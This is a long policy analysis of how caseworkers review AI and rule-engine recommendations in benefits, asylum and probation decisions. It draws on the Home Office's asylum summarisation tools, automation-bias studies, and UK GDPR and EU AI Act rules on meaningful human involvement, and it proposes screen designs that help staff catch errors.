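These entries are predictions from how each control works, not experimental results.

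The software should ask for a reason whether the caseworker accepts or rejects a recommendation, so that disagreeing doesn't take extra work. The reasons should be the same length, because asking for one word to accept and a paragraph to reject would still discourage disagreement. The agency can also compare the reasons caseworkers give. If those who accept a recommended refusal keep citing the software's own income figure, they are probably not looking at payslips.

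A named check tells the caseworker what to verify before she accepts. At DWP, software matches the medical condition a claimant describes to an entry in a standard list, and staff check the match before they accept it. A named check suits this task because the claimant's words and the proposed entry are short enough to compare in seconds.

The wording of the check also matters. A caseworker can tick a box labelled "I have checked the income" without looking. A field that asks for the date and amount on the latest payslip is harder to complete without opening the payslip, and once she has typed £1,200 beside the software's £1,900, she is unlikely to miss the difference. But a specific check only covers mistakes that someone anticipated. If the software had counted the wrong number of people in the household, matching income figures might make her more confident in a wrong refusal.

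When disagreeing with the software triggers a second review, as with Allegheny's high-risk reports, the review can discourage disagreement even more than a required reason does. An agency could instead base the extra step on the outcome for the applicant, requiring a reason and perhaps a second reader for every refusal, whether or not the software proposed it. Caseworkers could then no longer avoid the extra work by agreeing with the software. But they would have an incentive to grant doubtful claims, which an agency worried about overpayments may not accept.

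Editing before approval works best when the software asks about facts one at a time. The caseworker can then correct the income and have the system reapply the limit, instead of rejecting the whole recommendation and starting over. If everything is already filled in and the approve button is active from the start, the design differs little from a preselected default.

### Approving many cases at once

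The best-known account of batch decisions in American health insurance is *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It described a system that compared treatments with diagnoses and flagged claims where the pairing was not on its list. Company doctors then signed off the denials in groups. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took about ten seconds.

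At that average, 300,000 denials took only about 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors may have reviewed some claims properly, but they could not have read the patient's file for most of them, so most errors in the software's list would have carried over into the denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple sorting tool without AI that helped it pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That is a fair point about the harm, although patients can still be billed, but it is a weaker answer to whether a doctor had reviewed the claim. Customers sued the company in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

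A benefits agency could reproduce this arrangement with a "select all" box above a queue of proposed refusals. Suppose the queue contains 50 refusals and the software is right about 95% of them. A caseworker who approves them all at once will wrongly refuse two or three people, and nothing on the screen will have prompted her to look for them. Her click adds no human judgment, because she had no time to assess each file. If the agency believes that nobody needs to read these files, it should argue openly for automating the decisions.

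Batch controls are easier to justify for undoing mistakes. If a caseworker discovers that an outdated payroll record has produced 40 wrong refusals, she should be able to put all 40 on hold with one explanation. She would still have to look at each claim before deciding it.

### When staff almost never override

From 2014, Poland's labour offices used a computer system that scored unemployed people's answers to a set of questions and placed each person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Niklas reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019), written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, that they questioned fewer than one in a hundred of the system's decisions. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

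A low override rate can mean that the system is nearly always right. Even so, it puts a ceiling on how many mistakes staff can have corrected:

share of mistakes corrected ≤ override rate / error rate.

If the Polish system had been wrong about one person in ten, clerks who overrode 1% of its decisions would have corrected only a tenth of its mistakes, even if every override had been right. Nobody knows the error rate, partly because choosing the correct profile for an unemployed person is a matter of judgment. But the system reduced people's circumstances to a score and three categories, and it would have had to be remarkably accurate for so few overrides to correct its mistakes.

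Niklas attributed the clerks' behaviour to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Removing a drop-down list would do little about the last two. An agency that wants staff to reject bad recommendations also has to give them time to check each one, and protect those whose well-reasoned decisions turn out to be wrong.

### What the extra work buys

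Requests for reasons have a cost that grows with the caseload. Take a caseworker who handles 100 recommendations a day, rejects ten and needs a minute to write a short explanation:

| When she has to explain | Time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 10 minutes | Accepting is the easy way out |
| Every decision | 100 minutes | She may start pasting the same sentence |
| A random ten cases, whatever she decides | 10 minutes | Most decisions have no written reason |

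Asking for explanations in a random sample of cases takes no more work than asking about rejections only, and it doesn't penalise disagreement. But the software has to select the case and announce the request before the caseworker decides. If the request appeared only after she clicked "accept", she might learn to associate accepting, rather than rejecting, with extra work. She should also be able to explain a rejection in any other case, so that the agency still hears about faulty rules.

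A request that appears with every decision could plausibly become routine, but the evidence for this is indirect. For example, the radiologists in Fogliato's experiment left many sliders at zero. A benefits officer who must justify 100 decisions a day has even more reason to look for the quickest acceptable answer.

A drop-down list of reasons is quick to use, and an agency can count the results. If fifty rejections were marked "data out of date", an analyst would know to check the payroll feed. But the option doesn't identify which record was wrong, and a caseworker whose reason isn't on the list will choose the closest option.

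Free text takes longer to write and is harder to analyse, but it can show what the caseworker considered. An entry such as "April payslip shows £1,200; January figure predates the cut in her shifts" gives a supervisor something to check and the applicant something to challenge, unlike "Agree with recommendation". Even a specific entry doesn't prove careful thought, because staff can write a justification after making up their minds. A sensible compromise is a short list of problem types and one line for the evidence, which the software should leave blank. If the software offers a ready-made sentence, as the EMRT does, the extra step takes up staff time and the agency learns nothing from it.

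### Reviewing week after week

Even a well-designed form may lose its value if staff never find out what happens to their answers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed a chatbot's conversations with statistics students. The tutors were not caseworkers, and the study examined their experience of the work, not how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught. But it lasted much longer than most experiments on AI advice, and the tutors did the reviewing as part of their ordinary jobs.

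Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and write feedback on the chatbot's behaviour. By the first workshop, six weeks in, they found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer had held back their feedback to check its quality before students saw any changes, so for two months nothing they wrote changed the chatbot.

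In week nine, Faas and colleagues made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the chatbot's instructions based on what the tutors had told them.

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing feature most. The filter let them concentrate on conversations they found interesting, which would be risky in casework because a dull file can contain a serious mistake. The sharing feature would be easier to adapt to casework. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private channels, and caseworkers unsure about a recommendation may well do the same. A built-in way to ask a colleague would at least keep personal data inside the agency's system.

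In questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, including a better understanding of their role and their effect on the chatbot. However, they had used the new screen for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for a statistical test. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, since the chatbot's instructions had changed only once. Several wanted controls that took less effort, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with written comments only where necessary, or one comment for a group of similar conversations.

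The Home Office argues that reasons for rejection help it find faults. If it uses them for that purpose, it should tell caseworkers whether the faults they report have been corrected. A message such as "Your report led us to change this rule" would probably improve a caseworker's next explanation more than a longer list of options would. A caseworker who has reported the same outdated record five times without an answer learns to pick whichever reason is quickest to select.

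Some tutors valued the reviewing because they learned from the chatbot. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because people who learn a subject from a system may become less able to judge that system independently. A new benefits officer who learns the income rules by reading the software's proposed decisions could have the same difficulty.

The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had told them exactly how the chatbot should behave. They asked for shared guidance to make the results fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone in charge has to set it. A benefits officer who compares an income with a legal limit already has a standard. An official who is asked whether another three months of GPS tracking is "proportionate" needs guidance on what would make it disproportionate,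 and a way to record that answer.

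## What changes when the AI writes summaries, answers and drafts?

The Home Office's tagging tool gave reviewers a ready-made sentence for the record. A language model can write a new paragraph for every case and can also summarise the file an official reads before deciding.

A summary that proposes no decision is still a recommendation, because the software's selection of facts, their order and the wording can point towards one. "She claims that the transfers were a loan" and "Her sister confirms that the transfers were a loan" could both describe the invented applicant's file, but a caseworker who reads the first will probably be more suspicious. If caseworkers have no buttons for accepting or rejecting the summary, the agency won't have an override rate to help it notice when they follow summaries too closely.

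### Invented content, wrong rules and omissions

Suppose the caseworker opens the applicant's claim and finds this summary at the top:

> The applicant lives alone and works in a bakery. She earned £1,900 in January. Her bank statements show three equal transfers from one account. She did not list them as income.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits a letter from the claimant's sister explaining that the transfers were a loan, and a payslip showing that the claimant now earns £1,200 a month. A caseworker who relied on the summary would probably wrongly refuse the claim.

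The caseworker can find the omission only by opening the file or by already knowing about the letter. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't help, because the same four sentences would also be a fair summary of the file of an applicant with the same job, January income and transfers, but no letter and no newer payslip.

Other errors at least give her something to look up:

| Error | Example | How the caseworker could find it |
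|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "She said that the transfers were wages" | Look for the statement in the interview notes and fail to find it |
| Wrong rule | "A loan from a relative counts as income" | Read the rule, which in this city excludes loans |
| Omission | No mention of the sister's letter | Read the file |

General-purpose chatbots often get the rules wrong when they answer benefits questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests publicly available models on questions about US food benefits (SNAP). On 12 October 2026, the best model scored about 77%. Models did worse when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, a recent change in the law or several rules at once.

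In an earlier round of that test, models averaged 28% when they could not search the web or ask follow-up questions. Web search alone raised the average to 33%, follow-up questions alone raised it to 53%, and both together raised it to 58%. An assistant in case-management software should therefore probably ask about the client's circumstances before it answers. An agency's own tool may score higher than these public chatbots if it can search the agency's manuals.

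A long answer can also include a key fact but make it hard to find. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the chatbots often buried key facts in lengthy responses and rarely responded that they did not know something. One model produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

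### The Home Office's two asylum tools

A Home Office official deciding an asylum claim has to consider what the applicant said at interview and what is known about conditions in the applicant's country. The department has one language-model tool for the interview and another for the country information.

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. The official who reads the summary may not have conducted the interview. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat window where officials ask about a country. It finds and summarises passages from the department's country policy notes.

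The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools, which took place between May and December 2024:

| | ACS (interviews) | APS (country policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
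| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| References to the source | None | Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
| Check on accuracy | Specialists read every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete | 79% of survey respondents were confident in its accuracy |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The designers left source references out of the ACS pilot to keep the tool simple. Some users said this limited the time they saved, because the summary didn't show where to find anything in the transcript. Only 42% of survey respondents thought it gave them the right amount of information.

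The department also had reviewers check a sample of decisions. Similar proportions passed with and without each tool, and the Home Office concluded that neither had affected the quality of decisions. For ACS, this finding covers only summaries that specialists had already vetted, so it doesn't show what officials would have done with the 9% that the specialists removed, which matter most for over-reliance.

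The evidence on over-reliance came from interviews, in which none of the 11 ACS users thought a summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of this kind of influence, as the food-benefit experiment showed when caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. An official who never learns that a summary left something out has no reason to think it influenced her.

The survey figures are also based on only 26 responses. The evaluation reports that 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is about six people, but campaigners have repeated the figure as a share of caseworkers.

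#### Does the summary replace the transcript?

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, commissioned a legal opinion on the two tools, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026). The opinion objects that both tools write new text instead of indexing existing material, so they can filter out facts that the law requires an official to consider. It finds no such problem if the official reads all the source material properly. If she relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, her decision may be unlawful, because she must consider that fact herself, even if the software has processed it.

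Asylum interviews are particularly difficult to summarise. The opinion cites research which found that language models can neglect the middle of a long text, struggle with what a speaker only implies, and do less well with cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. An applicant might first mention torture halfway through a long interview, and only indirectly.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, said that officials must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed a newer Home Office statement that officials cannot use the tools "in isolation".

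In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) state that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. This and the minister's account could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict, because a caseworker can be required to read the transcript without being required to compare the summary with it. She might read the summary, skim the transcript the next day, and remember the summary's version when she writes the decision.

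According to the legal opinion, officials probably rely on the summaries, because it is hard to see how ACS could save time if they still read everything carefully. That is reasonable, but the pilot doesn't settle it. The saving of 23 minutes was 32% of the reviewing time, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. For a 50-page transcript, 49 minutes is about a minute a page. That may be enough to read it all for someone who already knows what the claim is about, and users did say that the summary helped them get their bearings. But the times came from users' own logs, so there is no way to tell whether they read every page or skipped some.

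Working conditions in asylum casework could make over-reliance more likely. According to EIN, the immigration inspectorate found that managers focused on productivity, training was compressed and quality checks were limited. In a recent year, about 42% of decision-makers left, typically after 11 months in the role. A new official with a target to meet may rely on a summary more than the people in the pilot did, and may know less about what a transcript usually contains.

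As an alternative, the opinion suggests a tool that labels the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. That would be safer because the official would read the applicant's own words and the software would have little opportunity to invent anything. But the list could omit a relevant paragraph, just as a summary can, and an official who reads only the listed paragraphs would miss it.

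The opinion also raises the question of why officials need APS when they could use an ordinary word search. A word search can't invent a policy, but it finds only the words that someone types. An official who searches a country note for "gay" may miss a paragraph about "same-sex relations", which a language model would probably find. The pilot results suggest that APS provides references, although the opinion assumes that APS, like ACS, does not.

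#### Results since the rollout

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published in October 2026, reports that all asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026. The group says both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their error rates may not be a good guide to those of newer models.

Specialists no longer vet every ACS summary before officials see it. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, based on the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests, that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. But the specialists may now be applying a different standard, so the tool has not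 necessarily become worse.

The marking rules are a bigger concern. As Illingworth describes them, a summary fails if the specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know a case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. A summary like the one of the applicant's bakery job might now pass, because it is consistent with the file and gives a quick idea of the claim.

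The Open Rights Group reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That figure is best treated as an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth gets about the same figure by dividing the 203 checks by roughly 70,000 cases, assuming every case had a summary.

Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 1,000 summaries in that time, a 22% failure rate would mean about 220 bad ones. Caseworkers may have noticed and corrected for many of these without reporting them, but seven reports are far too few to show that they are catching the errors.

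Applicants are the people most likely to notice an omission, because they know what they said. They can correct the transcript of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI. The legal opinion argues that fairness entitles them to see the summary and to be told about the AI. Showing applicants the summary would take time, but it would also produce a record of omissions, which the department's own marking rules give little weight to.

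### Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles

Nava's benefits chatbot, which inspired the simulated one in the experiment with 125 caseworkers, does cite the passages it used, with links to the originals. It searches documents that its developers have vetted and answers in plain language. If a question is outside its scope, it should say that it doesn't know the answer, or link to the topic.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers from six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was part of a web tool that the caseworkers used with clients. About 65% of those with access tried it, and those who did averaged 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use fell over time. Sites that dealt with clients quickly used it more than sites that supported them for months, and the most frequent users worked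 where managers and colleagues encouraged it.

Respondents were also divided on whether they would recommend the chatbot. While 40% were enthusiastic, the net score of 11 (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) implies that about 29% were critics. One possible reason is that the answers, though easier to read than the policy manuals, were still fairly hard, at the level of the last years of high school.

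The headline results cover use and satisfaction, but not how often caseworkers opened a citation or found that it failed to support the answer. The 40% improvement in accuracy claimed in the evaluation comes from the separate experiment and is a relative gain. The pilot therefore shows that a chatbot with citations can work in an office and that many staff will use it only occasionally, but not that the citations made anyone more careful. Logging clicks on the links would be an easy first step, since an agency could see within a week whether anyone opened them.

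### AI-written notes of meetings

Caseworkers may spend much of an hour writing up an hour-long meeting with a family, so tools that do the writing are appealing. The figures that government publishes about these tools tend to be about time saved. In England and Wales, every probation officer now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders. The Ministry of Justice announced in June 2026, in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, that the tool could free up the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year.

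That number is a projection. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* quotes the justice secretary's claim that the tool has already saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings. This is about ten minutes a meeting, which is believable. Neither figure includes how many mistakes the transcripts contained or how many of them officers corrected.

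Speech recognition can be less accurate for some racial groups, according to American research cited in the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group. The opinion also points to *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report on AI transcription in social care that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published in February 2026.

Unlike the reader of an asylum summary, a social worker checking an AI's meeting note was in the room, so she can notice that it leaves out the moment when a child went quiet. She is more likely to notice that afternoon than a week later, when the note may have replaced her memory of the visit. But the asylum transcript still exists after the software has summarised it, whereas an agency that deletes the recording of a home visit may have nothing left except the AI's note. A colleague who takes over the family then has no way to find out what the note omitted.

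The same problem can reach an appeal. Immigration judges are approved to use a version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the tool can summarise the evidence and list the issues in dispute, though judges may not use it for analysis. Choosing which issues to list involves some judgment. If a model used for the first decision and another used for the appeal both omit the same paragraph, the appeal will not be the independent review it appears to be.

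### AI that looks for food-benefit errors

US states are buying AI to check SNAP cases for mistakes, which can include those of their own staff. They have a financial reason to hurry. According to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*, a law passed in July 2025 ties part of what each state pays for the benefits to its payment error rate.

A Michigan official told state senators that the health department had begun using AI so that it can review more cases, according to News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In Florida, legislative leaders set aside $4 million for a contract, Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. The software company SAS promises that its product can calculate a more accurate error rate and identify ways to reduce mistakes and fraud.

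These are purchases, plans and a seller's promise, not measured results. The news outlet Marketplace reported that states were spending millions on systems it described as "untested". Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) saw little evidence of safeguards.

To measure the software's effect, a state would need to count the real errors it found, the correct cases it flagged, and the errors it missed. The financial penalty makes the wrongly flagged cases easy to neglect, because a family that loses a month's food money during an investigation doesn't add to the payment error rate the way an overpayment does. Caseworkers may also check a case less closely once the software has passed it.

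### Do citations help people catch errors?

Citations could help people catch mistakes or just make an answer look well researched. Three experiments discussed earlier, from 2025 and 2026, suggest that the effect depends on how easily people can see the evidence.

Links to sources helped in one experiment. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people accepted far fewer wrong answers when the relevant passages were on the screen than when they had only an AI's explanation. Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away, and people opened less of it when they also had an explanation to read. None of the three experiments concerned casework.

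A link to the source helps a caseworker catch an error only if she opens it and notices that the source doesn't support the answer. If she opens one link in five and spots nine mismatches in ten, she will catch 18% of the errors that the sources would reveal (0.2 × 0.9). Displaying the cited passage beside the answer should help more than improving the link, because she can then see without clicking when a citation is real but doesn't support the sentence it follows.

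None of this solves omissions, because information the model leaves out has no citation to check. That may be why Irons's participants did best with the full article when a question asked for a list or a summary.

### Designing for generated text

Designers have several ways to keep the source in view. Most of them catch one kind of error and miss another:

| Pattern | What it could catch | What it would miss | Has anyone tested it? |
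|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each sentence to its source passage | Invented content and slanted wording | Omitted facts | Partly, in the experiments above, with lay participants |
| Verbatim policy quotation | Misstated rules | An exception on another page | Only indirectly, through Irons's passages |
| Marked boundary between draft and record | Colleagues mistaking a draft for a finding | Errors that the caseworker adopts | Not in the experiments described so far |
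| Visible edits | Drafts that staff approve unchanged | Whether anyone read the file | Not in the experiments described so far |
| List of documents not read | Omissions from those documents | Omissions from documents the model did process | Not in the experiments described so far |
| Required reading of the source for decisive facts | All three kinds of error, for those facts | Errors about anything else | APS officials need to open the full policy note, but the pilot did not test this step separately |

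The two patterns for drafts, a marked boundary and visible edits, mainly help people who read the file later. A marked boundary keeps the model's text outside the official record until the caseworker adopts it. Visible edits let an appeal officer see, for example, that the model wrote "failed to declare" and the caseworker changed it to "did not list". A caseworker who has approved 200 refusal letters without changing a word may not be reading them, though a single unchanged draft may just have been good.

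The list of unread documents has to come from the software's log of what it processed, because a list written by a language model may be wrong too. An entry such as "Not read: handwritten letter, 2 pages" would lead the applicant's caseworker to the sister's explanation. For documents the model did process, the software could reverse the links and shade every passage the summary draws on. A caseworker scrolling through a transcript would then see long unshaded stretches and could read those first. This would be worth testing, although she might also conclude from the shading that the unshaded parts don't matter.

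The most demanding option is to require officials to read the source. The legal opinion recommends a version of this in which the software makes officials view the source and logs each step. A log can show that an official opened a page but not that she read it, so a named check on the content is better than a forced click. Checking every sentence this way would be slow, so an agency might limit the requirement to the facts that decide the outcome.

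The agency then has to choose those facts without using the summary, because a list based on the summary would leave out any decisive fact the summary omitted. The legal test is a better source. For the income-support claim, the decision depends on current income and household size, among other things, so the software would prompt the caseworker to find each of those in the file. She would have to look for the latest payslip even though the summary mentioned only January.

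## How can an agency tell whether caseworkers are reviewing or only approving?

A log can show that a caseworker opened the latest payslip, and a named check can show that she typed in its date and amount. Neither shows whether she would have rejected a wrong recommendation. An agency needs to know this to protect applicants, and in the UK the answer also affects which legal duties apply to the decision.

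### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

UK data-protection law has special rules for significant decisions that are "solely automated". Granting or refusing someone a benefit is significant because it affects their legal rights. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

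That wording took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An agency that automates a significant decision must tell the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data or other sensitive information.

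An agency whose caseworkers approve recommendations without reviewing them may be automating its decisions without realising it, and without offering the safeguards that automated decisions require. The problem could be worse with disability claims, because they depend on health data and the agency may not have met the stricter conditions for using such data in automated decisions.

The regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria for meaningful involvement ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The criteria don't mention screens, so the right-hand column is an inference:

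| What the reviewer should do or have | What it implies for the screen |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when she can still affect the outcome | The software sends no letter and stops no payment until she decides |
| Be able to influence the outcome | She can choose any lawful outcome, unlike reviewers using the Home Office's tagging tool, which had no option to end monitoring |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | The reject button works for her, and not only for her manager |
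| Understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The screen explains what the output means and what the system didn't consider, and training covers the rest |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | The payslip is as easy to reach as the recommendation |

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The draft rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The ICO also expects a record of how the reviewer was involved, and a time-stamped click on "accept" shows little about that. An agency could probably still ask for written reasons in only a random sample of cases, as long as the caseworker reviews every case and the record shows what she looked at.

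It is unclear whether rule engines make their own decisions. According to the draft, a system does not if it applies a simple rule that a person set, as when software accepts or rejects payment cards by type. Applying a fixed income limit looks similar. But an engine that combines dozens of facts about a household does much more than a card reader, and a wrongly coded rule can harm a claimant as much as a wrong prediction.

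The guidance is not final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the publication plan in ICO's *Technology* lists the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice that courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers could change the test sooner, because Article 22D lets them specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

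*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local-government body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that even when a decision passes the test and is not solely automated, other rules often require human review and transparency.

#### Red, amber and green in recruitment

The ICO has applied the test to a coloured display, though in recruitment. Most of the employers described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought their hiring software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green and also showed the manager their answers. She had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them, so the ICO counted those rejections as solely automated.

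So the same manager, using the same screen, actually reviewed some candidates but not others. An average for the whole queue would hide this difference, so a benefits agency should measure how staff review proposed refusals and proposed grants separately.

Organisations' accounts of their own checking are weak evidence. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The assessment also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers from people's continued involvement that solely automated decisions are rare. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have said the same about their own software.

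### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, as well as several used in asylum and migration.

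The duties were to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 implies that the screen should explain the system's limits plainly and have a working reject control. Its requirement that people be aware of automation bias is a low standard. A supplier might try to meet it with a banner on every case, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias. The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, because a supplier can hardly show that oversight is effective without measuring what people do, but the Act sets no maximum rate of over-reliance.

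EU data-protection law already restricts solely automated decisions, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice applied that restriction to a credit score. In the SCHUFA case, a person refused a loan had asked the credit agency SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

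A benefits agency can't rely on accept and reject buttons to show that officers review the recommendations. If officers refuse nearly every applicant with a red marker, a court may treat the marker itself as the decision. But careful officers could also agree with a good model nearly every time, so the agency needs evidence that distinguishes careful review from automatic approval.

Unlawful automated decision-making can lead to large fines. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports one under the same part of EU law. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber's process automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and the company has appealed. Because the suspensions were automatic, the case gives little guidance on a reviewer who approves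 everything.

### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Experiments had shown that people are poor at this, so adding a person doesn't reliably correct the algorithm's mistakes. He thought such policies could even do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by promising human oversight, and can then blame the official who approved the output.

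Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have a say in whether the plan went ahead.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports his doubts. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but people's own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said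 they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

The participants weren't caseworkers, and discrimination is especially hard for an individual reviewer to notice. An unfairly low score for one woman may look reasonable until someone compares it with the scores of similar men. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on reviewers to remove a model's bias, but weaker evidence that they would miss other errors, such as an outdated payslip.

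The main reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over her own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A benefits officer with no time to open the file lacks access to the relevant information, regardless of her job description, and the professionals who put their company first arguably lacked the right intentions.

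Some of the field evidence supports this reply. Allegheny's screeners resisted miscalculated scores, and children came to less harm when the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial could consult a score. In both settings, staff had information that the model lacked. These results suggest that "people can't oversee algorithms" is too strong as a general claim, but they don't show that a particular agency's staff can do it. Green and his critics would both want an agency that has only assumed this to produce evidence. They are more likely to disagree about how to respond to a bad result. A designer would want to try another screen design, while Green would question whether the agency should use the tool at all.

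### Why the override rate proves little

The share of recommendations that staff reject is the easiest figure to collect, and reports like those from the Home Office's IPIC tool could supply it. A very low rate, as in Poland's profiling system, means that staff can't have corrected many mistakes, but a higher rate doesn't show that they corrected any, because they may have rejected correct recommendations.

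Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and staff override 50. The override rate is 5% in every row of this table:

| Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

If E is the number of wrong recommendations, V the number of overrides and k the number of overrides that correct a mistake, the number of wrong decisions is

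E + V − 2k.

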